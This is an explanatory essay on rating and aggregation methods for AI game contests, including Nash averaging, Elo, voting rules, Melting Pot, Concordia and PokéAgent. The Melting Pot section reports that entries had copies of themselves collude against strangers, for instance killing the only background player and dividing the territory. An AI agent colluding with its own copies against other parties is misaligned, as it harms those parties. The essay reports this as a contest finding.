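In Game Arena's poker contest, GPT-5.2 beat all nine of its rivals. Nash averaging would rank those nine only by their results against GPT-5.2, so the other 36 of the 45 pairings would not count. A model that did badly against GPT-5.2 would rank low even if it beat the other eight.

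### Ties and sudden changes

When no entrant beats all the others, several share the weight and always tie for first place. For example, the top three bots in the 2011 AIIDE StarCraft contest beat each other in a cycle. If we consider only these three and count wins minus losses, the equilibrium gives Skynet 48% of the weight, Aiur 38% and UAlbertaBot 14%, and all three have a rating of 0.

This result depends on a few games. If Aiur had won 16 of its 30 games against Skynet instead of 19, the three bots would still have tied. If Aiur had won 14, Skynet would have beaten both rivals and received all the weight. UAlbertaBot's rating would then have dropped from 0 to −0.73, even though its own results were unchanged.

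Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a slight change in the data can make the equilibrium jump like this. A bot's average win rate changes much more gradually, since two games out of 60 can move it by only about three percentage points. Nash averaging therefore needs enough games to settle who wins each close pairing, at least among the strongest entrants.

### Models built to top the ratings

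A rating method can also influence what developers build. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, requiring every new model to reach the top of the ranking.

In the simulation, each prompt requires a mixture of skills, and each model has a level in every skill. One model's advantage over another on a prompt is the difference in their levels, weighted by how much the prompt depends on each skill. If prompts are on average 40% coding, 30% writing and 30% mathematics, an extra point of coding skill raises a model's average score by 0.4, compared with 0.3 for either of the others. A developer who wants only a higher rating should therefore keep improving the model's coding, even though writing and mathematics together make up 60% of what the prompts require.

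The simulation started with random prompts and models. At each step, it gave candidate models random improvements until one topped the ratings, then added that model to the field. One version kept the same prompts throughout, while the other also added the best of 64 random prompts at each step. Under Elo, the best prompt was the one that separated the models most, a criterion the developers of ArenaHard also used to choose its prompts.

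Liu and colleagues measured variety by *skill entropy*. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of the models' total ability in each skill, then

skill entropy = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

With four equal skills and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 2. If one skill has 70% of the total and the others have 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36. If there is only one skill, it is 0.

Across 32 trials, skill entropy fell steadily under Elo because new models concentrated on whichever skill was most common in the starting prompts. Adding prompts made this worse. Once the models differed mainly in one skill, prompts that tested it separated them best, so the simulation added more of those prompts, which increased the reward for that skill.

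Under equilibrium ratings, the models stayed varied. Liu and colleagues used a three-player game in which a "king" picks a model, a "rebel" picks another model to beat it, and a third player picks a prompt that separates the two. If the leading models are about equally good at coding, the third player gains by choosing prompts that test something else. The next model then has to improve at that other skill to reach the top.

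The simulation shows why chasing an average can lead to specialisation, but not how strong the effect is in practice. Its skills are completely separate, whereas training a real model to code may also help it with mathematics. Its developers care only about their rating, while real companies also have customers to please. Skill entropy doesn't measure how good the models are, and because it is calculated from the average of all the models, a group of very different specialists could score as high as a group of generalists.

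### A test with duplicate prompts

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on real data, using answers from 17 language models to the 500 ArenaHard prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers and also came first in the ranking. Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers, so the experiment is better evidence about the rating methods than about the models.

On the original prompts, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, though a few models moved one or two places. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. Its Elo rank had fallen significantly after 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500. Approximate copies changed the equilibrium ratings a little, but much less than they changed the Elo ratings.

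This is good evidence that the method resists a deliberate attempt to flood a benchmark with one kind of prompt. It is less clear that organisers should always ignore duplicates. Many visitors to Chatbot Arena may enter the same prompt because they need help with the same thing, and a ranking meant to reflect what people ask for should then count it more than once.

The method also needs results for every pair of models on every prompt. Comparing 17 models on 500 prompts, with eight judgements per pair on each prompt, takes 544,000 judgements. A language model can feasibly make that many, but Chatbot Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, and each vote covers one pair on one prompt. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that going further would be difficult.

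### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues instead use voting theory. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, then combine these rankings with a voting rule. Only the order within each task matters, so organisers don't have to convert points in one game into seconds in another.

Nash averaging also works with tasks. One player picks an agent and the other picks a task, trying to keep the agent's score as low as possible. A small example shows how the methods differ:

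| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Nash average | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 77.5 | 40 | 3 |
| Agent Y | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 1 |

X wins on average score and by votes, but Nash averaging ranks Y higher because it puts all the weight on task 4, where both agents do worst.

If the organisers add a copy of task 4, Y leads on average score, 72 to 70. X still wins the vote three tasks to two, but with three extra copies it would lose four to three. The Nash averages stay the same however many copies there are.

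Voting doesn't protect against duplicate tasks, although some voting rules protect against duplicate agents. Liu and colleagues consider this inadequate for a system in which anyone can submit prompts. Lanctot and colleagues think organisers should be able to give an important task more weight by repeating it, which is impossible if the method ignores copies. Both arguments are reasonable in different situations. Organisers who choose their own tasks can remove accidental duplicates and keep deliberate ones, while people who run a public website have less control over what is submitted.

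Lanctot and colleagues prefer a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which also uses an equilibrium. For each pair of agents, the organisers count the tasks on which each does better and take the difference. They use these differences as the payoffs in a game where two players each choose an agent, and the agents in the equilibrium mixture win. Removing the winners and repeating the process produces a full ranking. Unlike in Nash averaging, no player chooses which tasks count.

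Voting has a drawback too, because it ignores the size of each difference. An agent that narrowly wins three tasks and completely fails the fourth would beat an agent that does well on all four.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested how well some of these rules predict results, using 31,049 games that people played of the board game Diplomacy. They calculated rankings from most of the games and compared them with the outcomes of the rest. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by how many rivals they beat head to head, was the most accurate. It was clearly better than Elo, but the Borda rule, which awards points for each place, was clearly worse. The choice of voting rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of voting over Elo.

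### Objections to equilibrium ratings

The problem with task 4 in the example also occurs on real benchmarks. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 beat every other model on a majority of tasks. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and the rest on one other task. With those weights, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

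Nash averaging was similarly selective when it rated eight programs on 54 Atari games. It gave weight to only four games, and four programs tied for first. When Lanctot and colleagues added human scores and a program that moved at random, the method again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. Montezuma's Revenge went from no weight to 40%. All nine voting rules they tested put the program Rainbow first, and the order of the original eight programs hardly changed after the additions.

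Balduzzi and colleagues had drawn a more positive conclusion from an earlier Atari comparison of 20 agents. People tied with the best programs under Nash averaging, which suggested that programs had seemed better than people partly because the collection contained many games that suited them. This is a useful warning about the choice of games, but matching programs on a few difficult games does not mean that people play as well overall.

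The result also depends on how the organisers set up the game. In the example with agents X and Y, rescaling each task so that the worst score is 0 and the best is 1 turns Y's win into a tie. Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled the Atari scores this way. Lanctot and colleagues found that without that step, all the weight would go to Skiing, simply because its scores are large negative numbers.

With three players, the same rules can give several different rankings. Liu and colleagues found 128 equilibria in their ArenaHard game that each produced different ratings. They also found 80 in which every player made a single fixed choice. In some of these, the whole comparison rested on one request for a short Python function, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was king. They have a principled way to choose among the equilibria, which favours one that is relatively safe if the players expect different equilibria.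 But a developer who asks why a model ranks fifth will find this method much harder to understand than a win rate.

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that Nash averaging depends on the quality of its data and takes control away from the user. It seems most useful as a check on average rankings. If an entrant ranks high on average but low under Nash averaging, organisers can look for the weak opponents or repeated tasks that helped it.

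### Game Arena's chess bracket and full ranking

Kaggle Game Arena has used several of these approaches. Its first event, in August 2025, was a chess knockout for eight language models. Each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced (Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*). OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, against Kimi K2, o4-mini and finally Grok 4 (Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*). Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place (*OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final, Wins Kaggle's AI Chess Exhibition*).

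The official ranking came from a round robin with at least 40 games per pair, fewer than the hundred or more that Google had announced. With the ten models listed in tontuftechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), that makes at least 1,800 games, compared with no more than 32 in the knockout. The two rankings were:

| Model | Knockout | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1st | 1st |
| Grok 4 | 2nd | 2nd |
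| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3rd | 3rd |
| o4-mini | 4th | 4th |
| GPT-4.1 | Did not play | 5th |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Did not play | 6th |
| Claude Opus 4 | Quarter-final | 7th |
| DeepSeek R1 | Quarter-final | 8th |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Quarter-final | 9th or 10th |
| Kimi K2 | Quarter-final | 9th or 10th |

The top four were the same, in the same order. The large differences in strength between the models make this agreement less impressive. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives estimated human ratings of 1,686 for o3 and 1,395 for Grok 4. If that gap applies to games between them, o3 should score about 84%. Ignoring draws, it would then have an 88% chance of winning at least three games out of four, so a short match would usually be enough to separate them.

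The knockout and round-robin rankings were not fully independent either. The organisers seeded the bracket from preliminary test matches, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, and Google described the exhibition games as a sample of its matches. The clearest difference was that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were not in the knockout but finished above all four quarter-final losers in the round robin.

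Illegal moves also decided many of the early games. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* reports that only one quarter-final, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, had more checkmates than forfeits for illegal moves. A model could therefore win a match mostly by making legal moves until its opponent failed to. Nash averaging would reduce the value of such wins in a full ranking, but o3 would probably still have come first.

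### Werewolf, poker and the current ranking

Game Arena added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) shows a Werewolf leaderboard that ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating". In Werewolf, a team of villagers tries to identify the hidden werewolves by talking, so a model's results depend on its role and teammates as well as its opponents. This would make a plain win rate hard to interpret, which may be why the organisers chose another method. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places in both Werewolf and chess, which still used Elo ratings. That agreement is weak evidence about the rating methods, because the leaderboards cover different games.

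For poker, the organisers again ran a knockout alongside a full ranking, this time choosing the knockout's eight players from the top of the poker leaderboard. GPT-5 mini finished last of ten in the published ranking, so it presumably missed the knockout, which would have removed one of Grok 4's best sources of winnings. The full ranking still counted those winnings. Kelly's schedule listed both the final and the release of the full leaderboard for 4 February.

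By November 2026, Game Arena had ten games, and its combined ranking used a form of Elo instead of an equilibrium. Plomecka and colleagues designed the ranking to give each game equal influence, no matter how often the models play it. If models play 10,000 games of chess and 1,000 of Werewolf, pooling the results would make chess count about ten times as much. Equal weights prevent this and are easy to understand.

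Equal weights still let similar games count more than once. If the organisers added three more versions of poker, a model good only at poker would gain in all of them. Plomecka and colleagues deal with this by scoring each game on the skills it requires, so that organisers can see which skills the collection covers before adding another game.

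## Contests with unseen games and unseen partners

Some organisers have hidden the games, or the other players, until the final scoring to try to test how a program would do at a game it has never played. A better way of combining scores cannot measure this.

### Ten hidden arcade games

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, was a reaction to contests built around a single game. In *General Video Game AI*, Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) point to a car-racing contest whose entries got faster over more than five years but relied more and more on engineering specific to that game. To make such engineering impossible, the new competition had entrants write their programs without knowing which games they would play, and the organisers had to design new games for every event.

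The games are simple two-dimensional arcade games, and each set has ten games with five levels each. Entrants could practise on public sets and submit programs to a hidden validation set for a preliminary ranking, but a separate hidden test set decided the result.

In the main track, a program does not receive the rules, but it can copy the current state of the game and simulate the result of any action. It has 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

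Win rates were modest. In one experiment that Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe, a standard method, Monte Carlo tree search, won 32% of its games. This method simulates many possible sequences of moves and spends most of its time on the promising ones. A version that also rewarded exploring the level won 42%. In another study, giving the standard method up to 30 times as much time improved its results only slightly, so the variety of the games was a large part of the difficulty.

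### Winners that switched between methods

The competition had eight single-player events in this track by 2018:

| Event | Winner | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| CIG 2014 | OLETS | Tree search |
| GECCO 2015 | YOLOBOT | Chooses between methods |
| CIG 2015 | Return42 | Chooses between methods |
| CEEC 2015 | YBCriber | Combines methods |
| GECCO 2016 | YOLOBOT | Chooses between methods |
| CIG 2016 | MaastCTS2 | Tree search |
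| GECCO 2017 | YOLOBOT | Chooses between methods |
| WCCI 2018 | YOLOBOT | Chooses between methods |

The three events in 2015 used different test games and had three different winners. The change of games may not be the only reason the winners differed, since entrants could revise their programs between events. YOLOBOT won four times on different test sets, which is good evidence that it did not depend on one lucky selection of games.

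YOLOBOT and Return42 both check whether a game involves chance. If it does not, YOLOBOT looks for a complete solution with a search that tries the most promising states first. If the game turns out to involve chance, or the search takes too long, YOLOBOT switches to Monte Carlo tree search. Return42 uses path-finding in games without chance and random walks in the others.

Choosing between methods is useful because a technique that helps in one game often hurts in another. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) notes that programs' results vary widely across these games. In a set of games with more realistic physics, for example, tree search did better on average when it did not repeat each action several times, but in some of those games it lost every attempt without the repetition. A program therefore has to give up some games unless it can switch settings.

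Programs that selected among methods therefore won five of the eight events. Each method suited a large class of games and none was designed for a particular game, so the methods were not very narrow. OLETS and MaastCTS2 each won with a single general method.

The competition also had a learning track, in which programs could not simulate the game and had to learn from playing it. In 2018 the organisers published three games with two levels each and kept three more levels of each game secret. They also tested some sample programs of their own, with these scores on the first game:

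| Program | Hidden level 3 | Hidden level 4 | Hidden level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (a neural network) | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Prioritized Dueling DQN | 36.8 | −1 | −2 |
| Contest winner | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random moves | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| OLETS (allowed to simulate) | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

Level 3 was very similar to one of the training levels. DQN beat even OLETS there, but did about as badly as random play on the other two levels. If the organisers had hidden only level 3, DQN would have seemed to generalise well.

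That year had only two entries, both from the same group. The random player outscored the second-placed entry on all six levels where their scores differed but still ranked below it, possibly because the ranking counts wins before scores.

### Points for each game

To combine results from different games, the organisers rank the entrants within each game by win rate, then by score and then by time. The top ten get 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the highest total over the ten games wins.

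This rule rewards breadth. A program that comes second in every game gets 180 points, while one that wins seven games and finishes outside the top ten in the other three gets 175. The rule also prevents a game with very large scores from dominating the total.

However, adding an entrant can change the order of the others, even though the programs never play each other. Suppose A and B each win five of ten games and come second in the other five, so they tie on 215 points. A slightly weaker copy of A then enters and always finishes just behind it. B falls to third in the five games that A wins, so its total drops to 200 while A stays on 215. Near-copies could realistically have entered, because the organisers supplied a sample tree-search program that came third of 18 in 2014, and many researchers worked on variants of the method.

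A weighted average of scores avoids this problem, but the organisers must decide how much each game matters. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* describes the Orak Game Agent Challenge 2025, which tested language-model agents on four known games, with some hidden test cases. Pokémon and StarCraft II each counted twice as much as Super Mario or 2048, so an agent could do well by concentrating on those two games.

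### Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners

The Melting Pot contest of 2023 kept the games public but hid the other players. It used four environments in which players have partly conflicting goals. In Clean Up, for example, players can spend their time on work that benefits everyone or on collecting rewards for themselves. RoboCup's drop-in games also used unfamiliar partners, but those players were all on the same side.

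*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that each mixed copies of an entrant's program with background players that the organisers had trained. The entrant's copies were the majority in some tests and the minority in others. An entry's score was the average reward of its own copies.

Teams first practised on 22 public scenarios. For the final, 23 teams chose up to three programs each, and the organisers ran them on 51 hidden scenarios, with 80 repeats of each. Eight teams beat the best baseline, a program from earlier research.

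The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning to cooperate. Its authors wrote a separate set for each of the four environments and adjusted the rules after watching the results. The program could tell its own copies from the background players, get around obstacles and avoid attacks. The rules worked with partners the authors had never seen, so the entry did generalise in the sense the contest measured, but it would have been useless in a fifth environment.

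Entries could also score highly while treating strangers badly. Teams whose copies earned a lot often left the background players with little, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two copies of an entry killed the only background player and then divided the territory. The organisers had expected programs to learn through trial and error and had not considered that hand-written ones might exploit the difference between copies and strangers. The colluding prisoner's dilemma programs had won in 2004 by exploiting the same difference.

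The top two teams did very well in a few environments and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that ranking teams separately in each environment would have prevented this kind of victory, but it might not have. Under the General Video Game AI points system, a team that came first in two environments and outside the top ten in the other two would get 50 points, while a team that came fourth in all four would get 48. Ranking reduces the reward for an exceptionally high score, but four environments are too few for it to penalise specialisation much.

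The hidden scenarios were also less new than they could have been. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended, and teams had already spent ten days receiving scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios and revising their programs.

### Concordia's change of winner

Many of the same organisers ran the Concordia contest in 2024, this time with language-model agents in text-based scenarios. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between villages or played games on a reality show. Entrants wrote only the scaffold around the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win simply by paying for a better model.

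*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest with 25 teams. The organisers first tested the entries on 14 hidden scenarios, with new times, places, numbers of players and partners. The top five entries and a baseline agent then played one another in a final.

MegaMind led after the first stage. It was designed on the premise that no single strategy suits every interaction, so it chose among several "expert" personalities based on what had happened so far. In the final it came last on Elo, below the baseline. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the other agents throughout, while taking its own expected profit into account. Another single-strategy agent came third by estimating how much it could lose from each action.

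The first-stage ranking depended heavily on the aggregation rule:

| Entry | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final, by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Ranked pairs is a voting rule that accepts the clearest head-to-head results first and ignores later ones that would create a cycle. All four rules put MegaMind first, so an unusual choice of rule in the first stage does not explain its fall in the final. But its Elo lead over taehun_cgcal was only 24 points, which gives an expected score of 53%. In the final it was 128 points behind, which gives an expected score of 32%.

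In the final, all three voting rules ranked MegaMind higher than Elo did, placing it fourth, ahead of super_agent and the baseline. But their top three matched Elo's, so there is good evidence that MegaMind did worse against strong entries than against the organisers' background players. This may be because its personalities suited the simpler behaviour of those players. A single final with six agents is weak evidence against selecting among strategies in general, especially since YOLOBOT did so well with that approach.

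Two entries that used more direct kinds of recognition had little success. Sherlock, which tried to detect copies of itself and changed its strategy accordingly, came 23rd out of 26 agents, including the baseline, in the first stage. Secret AIgent, which looked for clones to cooperate with, came 20th.

The average score on the hidden scenarios was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the baseline. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest overfitting as a reason. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the model used for evaluation partway through, which could explain some of the drop.

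### A new task after two weeks

Organisers can also change the task during a contest. The annual programming contest of the International Conference on Functional Programming (ICFP) tried this in 2005 because its organisers thought three-day contests rewarded code that nobody could reuse. Findler's *Cops and Robbers* describes how 161 teams spent three days writing programs for a game in which five cops chase a robber. Two weeks later, the organisers announced a new rule that let cops secretly join the robber, and gave teams one day to adapt.

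The organisers designed the change to be easy for teams with well-structured code and tried to limit the advantage of having an excellent program from the first stage. They offered a separate prize for the best reuse of code, which they judged by reading the teams' code. Dylan Hackers, the team that won it, came second overall.

Nearly half the teams submitted nothing for the second stage. Findler blames a programming culture of quick, disposable work. That probably explains some of the missing entries, but other teams may have been busy that day or have lost interest. The format tested people as well as programs, much like RoboCup's rule changes, but teams had a day to prepare instead of months.

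In the second stage, teams had to beat the judges' own programs to qualify for the final. Two of the judges' cops joined the robber and then hid in a dead end. A program that accused them of being corrupt could take control of them, so accusations were a good way to qualify. In the final, corrupt cops were much harder to identify, and cops that only made accusations had an average place of 4.1 out of six. Those that only joined the robber averaged 2.92, and those that ignored the new rule averaged 3.33. Qualifying against fixed opponents had favored a tactic that worked poorly against the other finalists.

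Findler's team had planned a single-elimination final but dropped it because the result depended too much on how they grouped the entries. Instead, they drew random groups of six until the average places stabilized, which took 349 groups. In the final, robbers that tried to recruit cops averaged 2.91, compared with 4.54 for those that did not. The gap may not be due to recruitment alone, because better teams may also have been more likely to support it.

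### Hidden tests that do not decide the ranking

A hidden test has little effect on what entrants build if its results don't affect the ranking. The microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* (2025) list ten public maps for a simple strategy game and add hidden ones to discourage people from writing strategies for particular maps. However, only the public maps determine the ranking, because the organisers want to enter programs themselves and knowing the hidden maps would give them an unfair advantage. They publish the hidden-map results only for scientific purposes.

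An entrant who wants only to win can therefore still prepare for the ten public maps. The hidden results would show whether the winner had done so, but the winner would keep first place. The rules also give each program an hour to study a new map before its first game on it, so a program that needs preparation need not fail on an unfamiliar map.

In the PokéAgent Challenge of 2025, some of the opponents were hidden, and results against them counted. Entrants' programs fought Pokémon battles, in which players choose moves without knowing all the details of the opponent's team. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) explain in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that the organisers released some of their own programs as a starting point and kept several of the strongest private. Entrants could play against the private programs on the ladder but not download them.

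Ranking entries against both public and private programs showed which teams had gone well beyond the published material. Many entries ranked just above the best public program, while those that could compete with the private programs stood out. Teams that extended the public programs took 13 of the 16 places in the final brackets. However, the private programs were not a true held-out test, because entrants could practise against them for months.

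The contest had two sets of battle rules, one for the oldest version of the game and one for a recent version. FoulPlay, which searches possible sequences of moves, ranked first under the newer rules but eighth under the older ones. PA-Agent, a neural network trained on recorded battles, ranked first under the older rules and lost a close semi-final to FoulPlay under the newer ones. Both agents qualified under both sets of rules.

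Both top-ranked programs also won their brackets. The matches were best of 99. A program with a 55% chance of winning each game wins a match of that length about 84% of the time, compared with 61% for a best-of-seven.

All the leading battle programs used search or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) instead of using a language model to choose moves. The time limit put language-model agents further behind, because some ran out of time or had to switch to simpler methods. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with a longer time limit.

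A second track rewarded speed on a fixed, public route through the start of Pokémon Emerald. The winner, Heatz, used a language model to divide the route into small goals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to carry them out faster. It finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds, more than twice as fast as the best entry that relied on a language model throughout. The networks were trained for this route, and the contest did not test them on another.

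General models have since made progress in a similar game. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned the first badge in Pokémon Blue in 160,021 frames, about four times the human record. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140.

Hidden games and opponents are hard to reuse, like ARC's hidden tasks. Karten and colleagues released their private Pokémon programs after the contest and kept the leaderboard open. New entrants can now train against those programs, so the organisers will need new programs to test how entrants handle unfamiliar opponents.
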